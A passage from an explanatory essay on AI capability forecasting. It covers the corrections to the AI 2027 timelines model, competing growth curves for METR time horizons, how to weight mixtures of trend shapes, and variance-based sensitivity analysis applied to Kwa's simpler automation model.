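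m = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1))^x

At the halfway point this is 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Both formulas start at 1.1 and end at 8.5, but the faulty one has research speeding up much too early.

Adding up the days shows what the mistake does to the wait. With the formula as coded, a run takes 52% as long as it would at the 2024 pace, and with the intended formula it takes 65%. The figures below use Lifland's median speeds throughout and leave out the model's assumption that progress slows after 2029:

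| Run | No AI help | As coded | As intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 1.5 working months | 45 months | 23 months | 29 months |
| Exponential, 10 working years | 73 months | 38 months | 48 months |
| α = 10%, 1.5 working months | 29 months | 15 months | 19 months |
| α = 10%, 10 working years | 37 months | 19 months | 24 months |

The error shifts the forecast by 4 to 9 months in these runs. According to Lifland and Jurkovic's correction note, it shifted the model's median by about 9 months.

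titotal had found the symptom by running the equation backwards. With 1.1 as the present speed, it gave a speed of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI progress was now 66% faster than it had been then. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. A value below 1 also makes no sense for a quantity measured against research without AI, because it implies that the AI tools of 2022 slowed researchers down. The intended formula can't fall below 1. A check against the past can therefore expose a mistake that is hard to see in a forecast, where no data exist to contradict it.

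### What the corrections changed

The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Peter Johnson $500 each for their criticisms. With Lifland's parameters, the corrections to the time-horizon version together moved the median arrival date of a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability that one arrives by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The 27-month shift reflects several changes besides the added uncertainty in α. Fixing the interpolation bug alone accounts for about 9 months. Lifland also delayed the start of acceleration in most runs, and he replaced the simple treatment of AI help with a more detailed one that includes the size of the research workforce and the accumulated stock of research. titotal thought these additions had made the forecast later. The published totals don't separate the contribution of α, but the rough calculation above suggests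 that spreading α around 10% would barely move the median.

Lifland's 80% interval for this version of the model also changed, from 2025–2039 originally to 2026–2052 for May 2025, according to the table of results. The early end moved by about a year and the late end by thirteen. As with the median, several changes contributed.

titotal concluded from the size of the correction that the model was too poorly supported to base life decisions on. The AI Futures Project replied that a 30% chance by the end of 2027 was still substantial, and that revisions of this size are normal for a subject with little earlier work. Both positions are consistent with the numbers. A forecast that moves by more than two years in a few months should have had a wider interval to begin with, but a 30% chance is too high to ignore.

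The date in the *AI 2027* scenario was based on the judgement of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, rather than on this model. Lifland explained in episode *50* of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research, that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The timelines forecast came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning. Moving the scenario to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting. Correcting the model therefore weakened one argument for the date without removing the date's original basis.

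### The parameter d in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model replaces the choice between exponential, accelerating and slowing growth with one continuous parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor d, which equals 1 − α. Growth in the time horizon accelerates if d is below 1, is exponential if d equals 1, and slows if d is above 1. Forecasters can therefore give weight to values of α between zero and 10%, which the original AI 2027 model left out.

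The new model also measures doublings in a different unit, effective computation. The first doubling requires a certain increase in effective computation, the second requires d times that increase, the third d² times, and so on. The time each doubling takes therefore depends on how fast effective computation is growing. If companies buy computing power more slowly after 2030, later doublings take longer even when d is below 1. The model accounts for AI help with research separately, by making algorithms improve faster.

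Lifland's median for d is 0.92, meaning each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before. If the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, the limit is 56 months, instead of 45 with a d of 0.90. He estimated how hard doublings at different horizons would be relative to each other, without looking at what his answers implied for d. He also rejected values such as 0.7, which fitted past data poorly. He did not regard his estimates as strong evidence, but there was little other evidence. His answers suggested that a constant d makes growth accelerate too much at short horizons compared with long ones.

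AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full coding automation about 3 to 5 years later than the organisation's earlier models did, in significant part because it predicts less help from AI before that point. Between those models and this one, the team also came to think that it should have assigned accelerating growth a probability higher than the original 45%. On its own, that change would have made the dates earlier.

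In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa found that the result still depends heavily on d. Changing this parameter alone could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, with the later date coming from a d of 1. One of Lifland's colleagues replied that the same setting gave 2035 with their own values for the other parameters, including the required time horizon, which matters a great deal.

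The formula for T shows why d has so much influence when the threshold is high. Kwa gives the model's median threshold for an automated coder as 125 years, which is 20 doublings from 15 minutes. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, those 20 doublings would take 90 months if d is 1, but 46 months if d is 0.92. Slower growth in computing power after 2030 lengthens the 90-month wait much more than the 46-month one, because more of the longer wait falls after 2030.

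Kwa doubts that the time horizon is defined well enough for anyone to determine d. He expects direct measurements of how much AI systems increase researchers' output to give tighter estimates, so he left both the time horizon and d out of his own model. Lifland doubted that such measurements would be much more precise. He also thought Kwa's simpler model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output.

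## Uncertainty about the shape of the trend

A forecaster can draw every parameter of an equation from a wide distribution and still leave out a large source of error, because every run uses the same equation. If growth follows some other equation, more runs won't correct the forecast. Doubt about the form of the equations is called structural uncertainty.

### Two curves through the same points

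titotal fitted two curves to METR's 80% time horizons. One was the AI 2027 model's accelerating curve, with the first doubling of 4.6 months and the shortening rate of 8.4% that fitted best. The other was an exponential with a squared term in the exponent:

h(t) = h × 2^(Bt + At²)

Here t is the number of years since the model's start in March 2025, and the fit gave B = 2.17 and A = 0.1. The horizon grows at a rate of B + 2At doublings a year, so growth keeps getting faster but the horizon never becomes infinite. Both curves have three fitted parameters and start from 9.5 minutes.

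| Years from the start | Accelerating curve | Curve with a squared term |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| −4 | 4.0 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| −2 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 1 | 66 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 2 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 | 680 hours | 27 hours |
| 4 | 1.6 million hours | 200 hours |

The curves are almost identical over the six years of data, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second gives a horizon of a few months. Varying the parameters of the first curve would not reveal this difference, because the horizon eventually becomes infinite in every run with a positive shortening rate.

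titotal had only 11 data points and thought METR was right not to fit anything more complicated than an exponential. The AI Futures Project agreed that many different curves fit the past.

### The candidate shapes

In the running example, the horizon starts at 16 hours, the first doubling takes 4 months and the threshold is seven doublings away. The shape of the trend alone can change the wait from 21 months to forever:

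| Shape | Assumption | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 21 months |
| Exponential | Every doubling takes 4 months | 28 months |
| Subexponential | Each doubling takes 10% longer than the last | 38 months |
| One-time change of speed | Doublings take 7 months after the first year | 40 months |
| Levelling-off | The horizon never exceeds 1,000 hours | Never |

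The simplest argument for exponential growth is that a straight line on a logarithmic chart has fit the data reasonably well since 2019. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) adds a causal argument. Suppose the horizon is proportional to a power of effective training computation, which combines computing power with better algorithms. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to the combined growth rates of the two. If algorithmic progress depends on computing power for experiments, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of all computing power used for research and development.

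The same argument supports subexponential growth if computing power grows more slowly. Halving its growth rate eventually halves the horizon's growth rate. If computing power's growth rate halved after one year in the running example, and the horizon's growth slowed immediately, the last four doublings would take 8 months each and the wait would be 44 months. Limits on chip production, energy or investors' money could cause such a slowdown. titotal also lists regulation, the supply of training data and the number of talented researchers among the influences that the AI 2027 model left out.

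The history of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering, is consistent with a one-time change in the growth rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew 90% faster from April 2024, and that METR's horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models. A new training method can raise the growth rate without making it keep rising, and the faster rate might not last. *METR Time Horizons* expects a slowdown, but allows that better tools or progress on continual learning could bring superexponential growth instead.

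The argument for levelling off is that individual technologies improve quickly at first and then approach a limit. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) model an AI model's capability as the product of its basic ability and its reasoning ability, each following an S-shaped curve. They prove that a product of such curves with evenly spaced turning points keeps growing until the last curve levels off. Growth could therefore look exponential for years but continue only as long as new breakthroughs arrive.

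These shapes can also follow one another. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes progress that starts as an exponential at the speed of human research, accelerates as AI takes over the research, settles into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and finally reaches a limit. An equation for accelerating growth would then describe only the second phase.

### The dispute over superexponential growth

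Lifland and Jurkovic gave four reasons for accelerating growth, besides AI's help with research. One was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them, but titotal pointed out that this implies slower growth. If GPT-4 was released seven months after its training ended and a later model only one month after, their training ended six months further apart than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another reason was the recent speed-up, which a one-time change explains equally well. The AI Futures Project now relies mainly on the other two.

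A task's length is the time a person takes to do it, so an AI system that could do everything people can do, reliably enough, would have no upper limit on its horizon. If a finite amount of effective computation is enough to build such a system, the horizon must reach infinity at a finite point, which an exponential trend never does.

titotal finds the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable. Read literally, it refers to a task that would take a person forever, and an AI system with a horizon of even 1,000 years would already be extremely powerful. Lifland and Jurkovic had raised a different difficulty in their original forecast: METR scores success in absolute terms, without comparing AI with people. If an AI system's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, it will eventually drop below 80%, however good the system is, and the horizon will be finite.

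Lifland later answered with a thought experiment about human programmers working 100 times faster. If one attempt at a task succeeds 2% of the time, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of producing at least one success. The programmers would then pass the 80% mark, provided they could tell which attempt worked. But failures on very long projects often share a cause, such as a misunderstanding of the goal, that repeating the project would not remove.

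Even if the argument is right, it shows only that growth must accelerate at some point. The AI Futures Project concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, though it considers such an abrupt change unlikely. Acceleration matters for a 2,000-hour threshold only if it starts before the horizon reaches that length.

Part of this dispute is about what to measure. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI systems with human reliability at each task length, instead of with a fixed success rate of 50% or 80%. Its author later commented under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* that human-relative horizons probably grow hyperbolically, reaching infinity on a finite date, while METR's measure probably grows exponentially. The author added that existing human data are not good enough for an accurate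 prediction. A forecaster who uses METR's fixed success rates therefore can't assume that the trend in METR's horizons has the same shape as the trend in human-relative horizons.

The AI Futures Project's second argument is that long tasks depend on a common set of skills: planning, dividing up the work, and noticing and correcting mistakes. Short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which differs from one task to the next. Improving the common skills should help with all long tasks, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 might require less progress than going from one minute to two. The original forecast included a guess that going from a week to a year was half as hard as going from an hour to a week. Each step is roughly six doublings, and 0.9^6 is 0.53, so the guess matches a shortening rate of 10%.

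titotal replies that AI systems learn from examples, and far more examples exist for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur might manage a week's programming by following tutorials, but a year-long project needs someone with years of experience. Neither side has measurements to settle the matter. Lifland expects substantial acceleration to begin somewhere between weeks and months, which is beyond the longest tasks METR had in March 2026.

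### Statistical comparisons of the shapes

Several analyses since 2025 have tested the possible trend shapes on the same kind of data, and they agree most on the speed-up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration.

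Two forum analyses favour a bent line over a straight one, based on the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations* found that lines with a breakpoint had a better AIC than both a straight line and a quadratic curve. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* removed a random 20% of the points, repeated this thousands of times, and concluded from the BIC that a bent line clearly fitted better, but warned that METR's methods might have produced the bend. Agreement with Epoch AI's index doesn't settle the question, because *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that both measures could share the same artefact.

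A bend in the past still leaves the future open, as *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows. It fitted four shapes to METR's results and scored them with leave-one-out prediction, which estimates how well a model predicts an observation that was not used to fit it. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, which the analysis considered too little to choose between the shapes. Three of them gave these dates for a 50% horizon:

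| Growth in ability | One month: mean date | 125 years: mean date | 125 years: 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |

For the 125-year threshold, changing the shape moves the mean by 31 months, more than the full width of the exponential's 95% interval. For the one-month threshold, it moves the mean by 10 months. The fourth shape, which levels off, almost never reached either threshold. The analysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, and the estimate of that date hardly moved from the initial assumption. The data therefore contain almost no information about when, or whether, the horizon would become infinite.

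Stronger claims for one shape have not held up. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* claimed in 2025 that a hyperbola fitted better than an exponential. A reader refitted both with the same method and found that the exponential fitted better, with a total error of 0.107 compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola. The author accepted the correction.

Ge and colleagues argued the opposite, that an S-shaped curve was at least as plausible as an exponential. Their simple S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, and had passed its point of fastest growth on 6 June 2025. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They fitted their curve to the horizon itself, where the newest models dominate the error, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithm. They also measured the error on the same data they used to fit the curve.

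New data soon contradicted that curve. An S-curve reaches half its final height when growth is fastest. GPT-5, released two months after the curve's point of fastest growth, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling must be below 5 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval starting at 5.3 hours. This rules out a ceiling of 5 hours, but not a much higher one, such as 500 hours.

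The shape of the trend also depends on the unit used to measure progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI system's ability separately from its time horizon and found that ability, once rescaled, followed almost exactly the same path as METR's published horizons. But there is no obvious reason for the relation between a task's length for humans and its difficulty for AI to stay the same beyond 30 hours. Steady gains in ability will look like a sudden acceleration in the time horizon if difficulty hardly rises over some stretch of longer tasks, and like a slowdown if it rises steeply.

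### Mixing several shapes

A forecaster who can't choose one shape can include several in a mixture. Each run then has three steps:

1. Choose a shape at random, with a probability equal to its weight.
2. Draw the parameters from the distributions for that shape.
3. Calculate the date with that shape's equation.

The second step needs a separate distribution for each shape because the shape affects which parameter values are reasonable. With Kokotajlo's settings in the AI Futures Model, replacing accelerating growth with exponential growth moved the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about 4 months, the predicted date was 2030.

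With Lifland's median settings, the original AI 2027 model gives a wait of 37 months if growth is superexponential (45% of runs), 73 months if it is exponential (45%) and 168 months if it is subexponential (10%), before any help from AI in research. If each wait has a lognormal distribution with an 80% interval that extends by a factor of 1.3 on either side of these values, the combined distribution has peaks at about 36 and 70 months. Arrival around month 53, between the two peaks, is only a third as likely as arrival around the first peak.

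The percentiles depend heavily on the weights:

| Superexponential / exponential / subexponential | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 60% / 10% | 34 months | 67 months | 119 months |
| 45% / 45% / 10% | 32 months | 58 months | 118 months |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 30 months | 45 months | 116 months |

With Lifland's weights, accelerating runs make up 45% of the total, and nearly all of them finish before the median. The median falls where another 5% of runs have finished, which is early in the exponential group and in the gap between the peaks. Once accelerating runs make up more than half the total, the median moves into their group. The median is 22 months earlier in the last row than in the first, although the growth rates and thresholds are the same.

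Wide parameter distributions can hide the two peaks. Two equally weighted bell curves with the same standard deviation have separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. The logarithms of 37 and 73 differ by 0.68, which is 3.3 standard deviations in the example above but only 1.4 with the doubling-time distribution that Lifland and Jurkovic used. With their distribution, the mixture has a single peak, which could make the shapes appear to agree.

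The ends of this smoother distribution still depend on the weights. About 9% of its runs finish within two years, and about 94% of those are accelerating runs. If the weight on acceleration rose to 60%, with the increase taken from exponential growth, the chance of arrival within two years would rise to 12%.

### Choosing the weights

Bayes' rule updates the weights by multiplying the odds of one shape against another by how much better the first predicted the data. Suppose new measurements are twice as likely under accelerating growth as under exponential growth. A forecaster who gave acceleration 20% moves to 33%, and one who gave it 60% moves to 75%. This fits the conclusion in the analysis of the four shapes that "Your priors rule here", since both forecasters saw the same evidence but it was too weak to bring them to agreement.

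New measurements will help distinguish titotal's two curves once they differ by more than the measurement error. For February 2026, the accelerating curve gives an 80% horizon of 57 minutes and the other gives 41. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, a little over an hour, is closer to the accelerating curve but too uncertain to settle which is right. By March 2027 the curves differ by a factor of 3.4, which a good measurement might detect.

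A mixture also leaves out any shape nobody thought of. Lifland tried to allow for this outside the AI Futures Model by moving his median for the automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown mistakes and possible data shortages.

### What backcasting can decide

Backcasting, which means running a model into the past and comparing the result with what happened, is good at exposing errors. titotal's backcast of the AI 2027 model led to the discovery of the faulty formula for AI's help with research. It also showed that the accelerating curve fitted the historical horizons badly. After the AI Futures Project fixed the formula, the accelerating curve fitted much better and the exponential one fitted the three earliest points worse. The organisation called the improved fit partly luck, because it had not run this test before publishing.

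A backcast can also rule out a shape with particular parameters. GPT-2 came out in February 2019, about 73 months before the model's start. If the doubling time had always been 4.5 months, a 15-minute horizon in March 2025 would imply a horizon of about a hundredth of a second for GPT-2, while titotal's fitted curves give nearly a second. Growth therefore can't have been exponential at the recent rate all along. It may have accelerated steadily or switched once from a slower rate to a faster one, and the backcast alone can't show which.

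The result also depends on how much weight the older data get. The AI Futures Project gives less weight to models before GPT-3.5, because METR tested them on very short tasks that differ from the later ones. titotal objected when the organisation left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off a published graph, since including them made its curve look worse. Whatever weight the early points get, a backcast can't distinguish between two curves that match over the past, or reveal a limit that growth has not yet reached.

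### Runs that never arrive

A subexponential trend in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last eventually reaches any threshold, but a trend that levels off below the threshold never does. Runs that level off this way have no arrival date, so a program that averages or sorts the recorded dates may leave them out. The remaining dates then show only when the milestone arrives, assuming that it does.

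Suppose that the runs that arrive have a median wait of 36 months and an 80% interval from 18 to 72 months. Counting the others as later than every date changes the forecast as follows:

| Share of runs that never arrive | Chance of arrival within 36 months | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 36 months | 72 months |
| 20% | 40% | 19 months | 43 months | none |
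| 40% | 30% | 21 months | 61 months | none |
| 60% | 20% | 25 months | none | none |

If a share q of runs never arrives, the true median is the time by which a fraction 0.5/(1 − q) of the other runs have arrived. With q at 20%, that is the 62.5th percentile of the arriving runs. Dropping the runs that never arrive would make the median 7 months too early and raise the chance of arrival within three years from 40% to 50%. The early percentiles change least, so the mistake is easy to miss in a forecast focused on early dates.

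The crossing dates from the four-shape analysis need this correction because its tables leave out the shape that levels off. A forecaster who gives all four shapes equal weight should count a quarter of the runs as almost never crossing the threshold. The combined median is then roughly the date by which two thirds of the other runs have crossed it.

A forecaster can also exclude these runs without noticing. For the more complex AI 2027 model, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-curve to scores on RE-Bench to estimate when AI would reach a score of 1.5. They assumed a ceiling of 2.0 and found that varying it from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. titotal pointed out that every ceiling they tried was above the target, whereas with a ceiling of 1.4 AI would never have reached it. When he let the data determine the ceiling, the fitted curve had already almost levelled off. He didn't believe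 that result either, because data rarely show where an S-curve will level off until growth has clearly begun to slow.

Runs that are still below the threshold when a simulation ends should stay in the total, whether they would cross it later or never. If a simulation stops in 2050 with 15% of its runs unfinished, the forecaster can report an 85% chance of arrival by 2050 and any percentile up to the 85th. The 90th percentile is after 2050 or doesn't exist.

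## Finding out which inputs matter

A Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain a date is, but not which inputs make it uncertain. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which measures the overall spread, from sensitivity analysis, which traces that spread back to the inputs. A forecaster needs a sensitivity analysis to decide which inputs to measure better and which can safely stay fixed.

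Forecasters commonly use one of three methods to find out which inputs matter. They can change one input while holding the others at their best-guess values, change one input while the simulation samples the others, or estimate how much of the variance in the result comes from each input.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method starts from a run with every input at its best guess. The forecaster sets one input to a low value and then a high one, records the resulting dates, and resets it before moving on to the next. Any change in the date must come from the input that changed, so the result is easy to explain.

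This method misses interactions, which occur when the effect of one input depends on the value of another. The threshold and the shortening rate in the AI 2027 model interact strongly. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a starting horizon of 15 minutes, the waits are:

| Shortening rate | Threshold of 1 working month | Threshold of 1,200 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 months | 41 months |
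| 0 | 42 months | 104 months |

Suppose the best guess is a shortening rate of 10% and a threshold of one month, which gives a wait of 28 months. Raising the threshold on its own adds 13 months, and lowering the shortening rate to zero on its own adds 14. Adding both increases to 28 gives 55 months, but a run with both changes gives 104.

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* presents a geometric argument against changing one input at a time, and Saltelli and colleagues also use this argument. If the ranges of three uncertain inputs are the sides of a cube, changing one input at a time from the centre can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, where all three inputs are extreme at once. Every tested point lies within the sphere that just touches the faces. That sphere fills about half of the cube, but the equivalent sphere fills only 1.6% of the space for eight inputs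 and 0.25% for ten.

When the effects of the inputs simply add up, as in log T = log τ + log n, changing one input at a time describes the model completely, and the untested combinations of inputs don't matter. Most models don't have this property. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than a tenth of them, yet about a third used one-at-a-time methods.

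### Changing one input while the others vary

A forecaster can instead hold one input at a chosen value, run the whole simulation with random draws for the rest, and record the median or average date. Repeating this for several values produces a curve showing how the date changes with that input.

If both thresholds in the table are equally likely, lowering the shortening rate from 10% to zero raises the average wait from 34.5 to 73 months. The 73-month average includes the 104-month case, which was not covered by the one-at-a-time test. But the averages don't show how the effect of the shortening rate depends on the threshold. The same change adds 14 months at the lower threshold and 63 at the higher one.

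### Splitting the variance

Sobol indices divide the variance of a result Y between its inputs. The first-order index of an input Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result for a given value of Xᵢ, so the numerator measures how much the curve from the previous method rises and falls. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) interprets the index as the share of the variance a forecaster could expect to remove by fixing that input.

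The total effect is

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) explains the numerator of the total effect Tᵢ as the variance expected to remain once every other input is known. The total effect includes the input's own contribution and all its interactions, so a gap between Tᵢ and the first-order index Sᵢ means that the input interacts with others. If the total effect is close to zero, the input can stay fixed with almost no effect on the model's output. A first-order index close to zero doesn't justify fixing the input, because it could still matter in combination with others.

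If the four cases in the table are equally likely, the first-order index is 43% for the shortening rate and 40% for the threshold. Their interaction accounts for the remaining 17% of the variance, so their total effects are 60% and 57%.

In the running example, log τ has a variance of 0.116 and log n has a variance of 0.027, so the doubling time accounts for 81% of the variance of log T and the number of doublings for 19%. Fixing τ cuts the standard deviation of log T from 0.38 to 0.16. Fixing n cuts it only to 0.34, which would narrow the 80% interval for the wait from 18–47 months to 19–45. Knowing the starting horizon exactly would barely improve this forecast, so a forecaster with time to study one input should choose the doubling time.

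Measuring the wait in months instead of logarithms introduces a small interaction, because a longer doubling time adds more months when there are more doublings. The first-order indices become 80% and 18%, and the interaction accounts for the other 2%. When the first-order and total indices are this close, *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) recommends reading each input's contribution almost directly from its first-order index.

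For a model too complicated to solve by hand, a forecaster can estimate the indices by simulation:

1. Draw two independent sets of runs, A and B, and calculate their dates.
2. For each input, make a mixed set that takes that input from A and all the others from B, and calculate its dates.
3. Divide the covariance between the dates in A and in the mixed set by the total variance. The two sets share only the chosen input, so this gives its first-order index.
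4. Take half the average squared difference between the dates in B and in the mixed set, and divide it by the total variance. The two sets differ only in the chosen input, so this gives its total effect.

With 1,000 runs in each set, a model with 33 inputs needs 35,000 runs. Estimating every interaction separately would be impractical. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) explains that a model with d inputs has 2^d − 1 sensitivity indices, so a model with 33 inputs has 8.6 billion.

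The standard Sobol variance decomposition requires independent inputs and an output with finite variance. If some runs of a model never reach the milestone, the arrival date doesn't have a finite variance, so the analysis has to use a different output, such as whether the milestone arrives by 2035.

The indices also depend on the ranges the forecaster chose. If the threshold in the running example were treated as uncertain, the doubling time's share of the variance could fall from 81% to about 57%. A fixed parameter always has an index of zero, however strongly it affects the date, because it contributes no variance.

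### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa's simpler forecasting model for METR is a published example of this. Kwa built it and wrote it up in about 15 hours. He deliberately chose conservative assumptions, namely that AI systems never automate all of AI research and development, that time-horizon growth has no superexponential term, and that extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage of work on another.

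The model consists of two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of AI software, L the amount of human labour, C the amount of computing power and f the share of research tasks that AI can automate. C × S is effective computation, and E is the level of it at which AI can automate half the tasks. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and computing power contribute to research. β measures how quickly further software improvements become harder to find, and v how readily better AI turns into more automation. (α and β have nothing to do with the shortening rate or with the slope of METR's success curve.)

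The first equation describes how research improves software. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour on each remaining one, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The second describes how better software and more computing power lead to further automation, which feeds back into the first.

Kwa based his eight assumptions on other models and on asking around:

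| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency, January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of tasks automated, January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share of the exponents, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the exponents, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Diminishing returns, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
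| Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then by a factor that falls from 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058 |

The median date for 99% automation is in 2032, and by 2035 most runs have research output 300 to 3,000 times higher than at the start.

Kwa tests the model's sensitivity by changing one input while the simulation samples the others. Higher values of β and 1/v delay 99% automation most, and the other sampled inputs have modest effects. He explains that labour's share matters little because labour and computing power both grow quickly, so shifting weight between them changes research output less than one might expect.

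The equations show why the other two matter. Rearranging the second one gives

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

Going from 37.5% automation to 99% raises the left side of the equation from 0.6 to 99, a factor of 165. Effective computation must then grow by a factor of 165^(1/v), which is about 2,100 if 1/v is 1.5 and about 2 billion if it is 4.2. At a constant growth rate, the time this takes is proportional to 1/v, as it is to the doubling time in the simple time-horizon model. David Rein, also of METR, would put 1/v between 2.1 and 4.2, which removes the earliest dates.

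The first equation includes diminishing returns. Once software has become 1,000 times more efficient, maintaining its growth rate requires 8 times as much research output if β is 0.3 and 1,000 times as much if β is 1.

Kwa found that the median stays before 2036 unless 1/v is above 3.6, and that even a β of 0.9 gives 2034. He concluded that dates after 2036 would need high values of both. If the triangular distributions peak in the middle of their ranges, 1/v exceeds 3.6 in about 10% of runs and β exceeds 0.9 in about 4%. Because Kwa draws them independently, both happen in only 0.4% of runs. If a common cause, such as AI progress being harder than expected, made both high, the figure could be as large as 4%. The model's low probability of very slow progress therefore depends partly on the assumption of independence.

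### What the fixed inputs hide

Three of the eight assumptions have only one value: present software growth, the path of human labour and the path of computing power. Kwa's sensitivity analysis can't show their influence. Solving the two equations numerically gives a rough idea of it. With each sampled input in the middle of its range, the model reaches 99% automation around August 2032, close to Kwa's median. Changing one input at a time from there gives these approximate dates:

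| Input | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Slowness of automation, 1/v (sampled) | End of 2028, at 1.5 | Mid-2037, at 4.2 |
| Diminishing returns, β (sampled) | End of 2029, at 0.3 | End of 2034, at 1 |
| Share automated in January 2026 (sampled) | Late 2031, at 50% | Late 2033, at 25% |
| Present software growth (fixed) | Autumn 2031, at 60-fold a year | Early 2033, at 3-fold a year |
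| Growth in computing power (fixed) | Early 2032, if it stays at 2.6-fold after 2029 | About 2039, if its exponential rate is halved throughout |

Halving the growth of computing power delays the milestone by nearly seven years, more than any change to a sampled input. Such slow growth is a pessimistic case, but a simulation that gave it even a small probability would have a longer late tail than Kwa's.

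Varying present software growth from 3-fold to 60-fold, the whole range of published estimates, changes the date surprisingly little. In this model, β pulls software growth towards the rate that growing research inputs can sustain. But the test is misleading because it changes the growth rate without changing β. If recent growth has been steady, β should roughly equal the growth rate of research output divided by that of software. With Kwa's inputs, that ratio is about 0.7 for 3-fold growth, 0.5 for 5-fold and 0.2 for 60-fold. A forecaster who believed the highest estimate would therefore also need a β below Kwa's range, which would bring the date forward much further. The model's uncertainty about β already includes some of the uncertainty about software growth.

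A commenter under Kwa's post also found that computing power mattered a good deal. They first changed the research equation so that a shortage of either labour or computing power could hold back progress, which made the forecast perhaps two years later. They then set β to a trillion, which stopped software progress completely, but the model still reached 99% automation by 2045 from growth in computing power alone. The commenter concluded that the path of computing power and the shape of the automation curve seemed to determine much of the result, but could not judge whether the curve was plausible. Kwa agreed that its shape was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

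*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that computing power, not research labour, limits progress. Its link between computing power and the time horizon depends on this assumption, and would no longer hold if AI systems could keep improving software without more computing power.

### Whether a model should be precise

Kwa wanted to replace d, the AI Futures Model's poorly measured growth factor, with data on uplift, or how much more work researchers get done with AI than without it. In his model, an uplift of u means AI has automated a share 1 − 1/u of the work.

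In the discussion under the post, Kwa used uplift to argue against very late dates. The AI Futures Project's website gave an uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026, equivalent to 37.5% automation. If automation was at most 20% a year earlier, the logarithm of f/(1 − f), where f is the automated fraction, rose by at least 0.88 that year. At that rate, automation would reach 95% in about four years. Kwa thought this should already reduce the probability of dates in the late 2040s.

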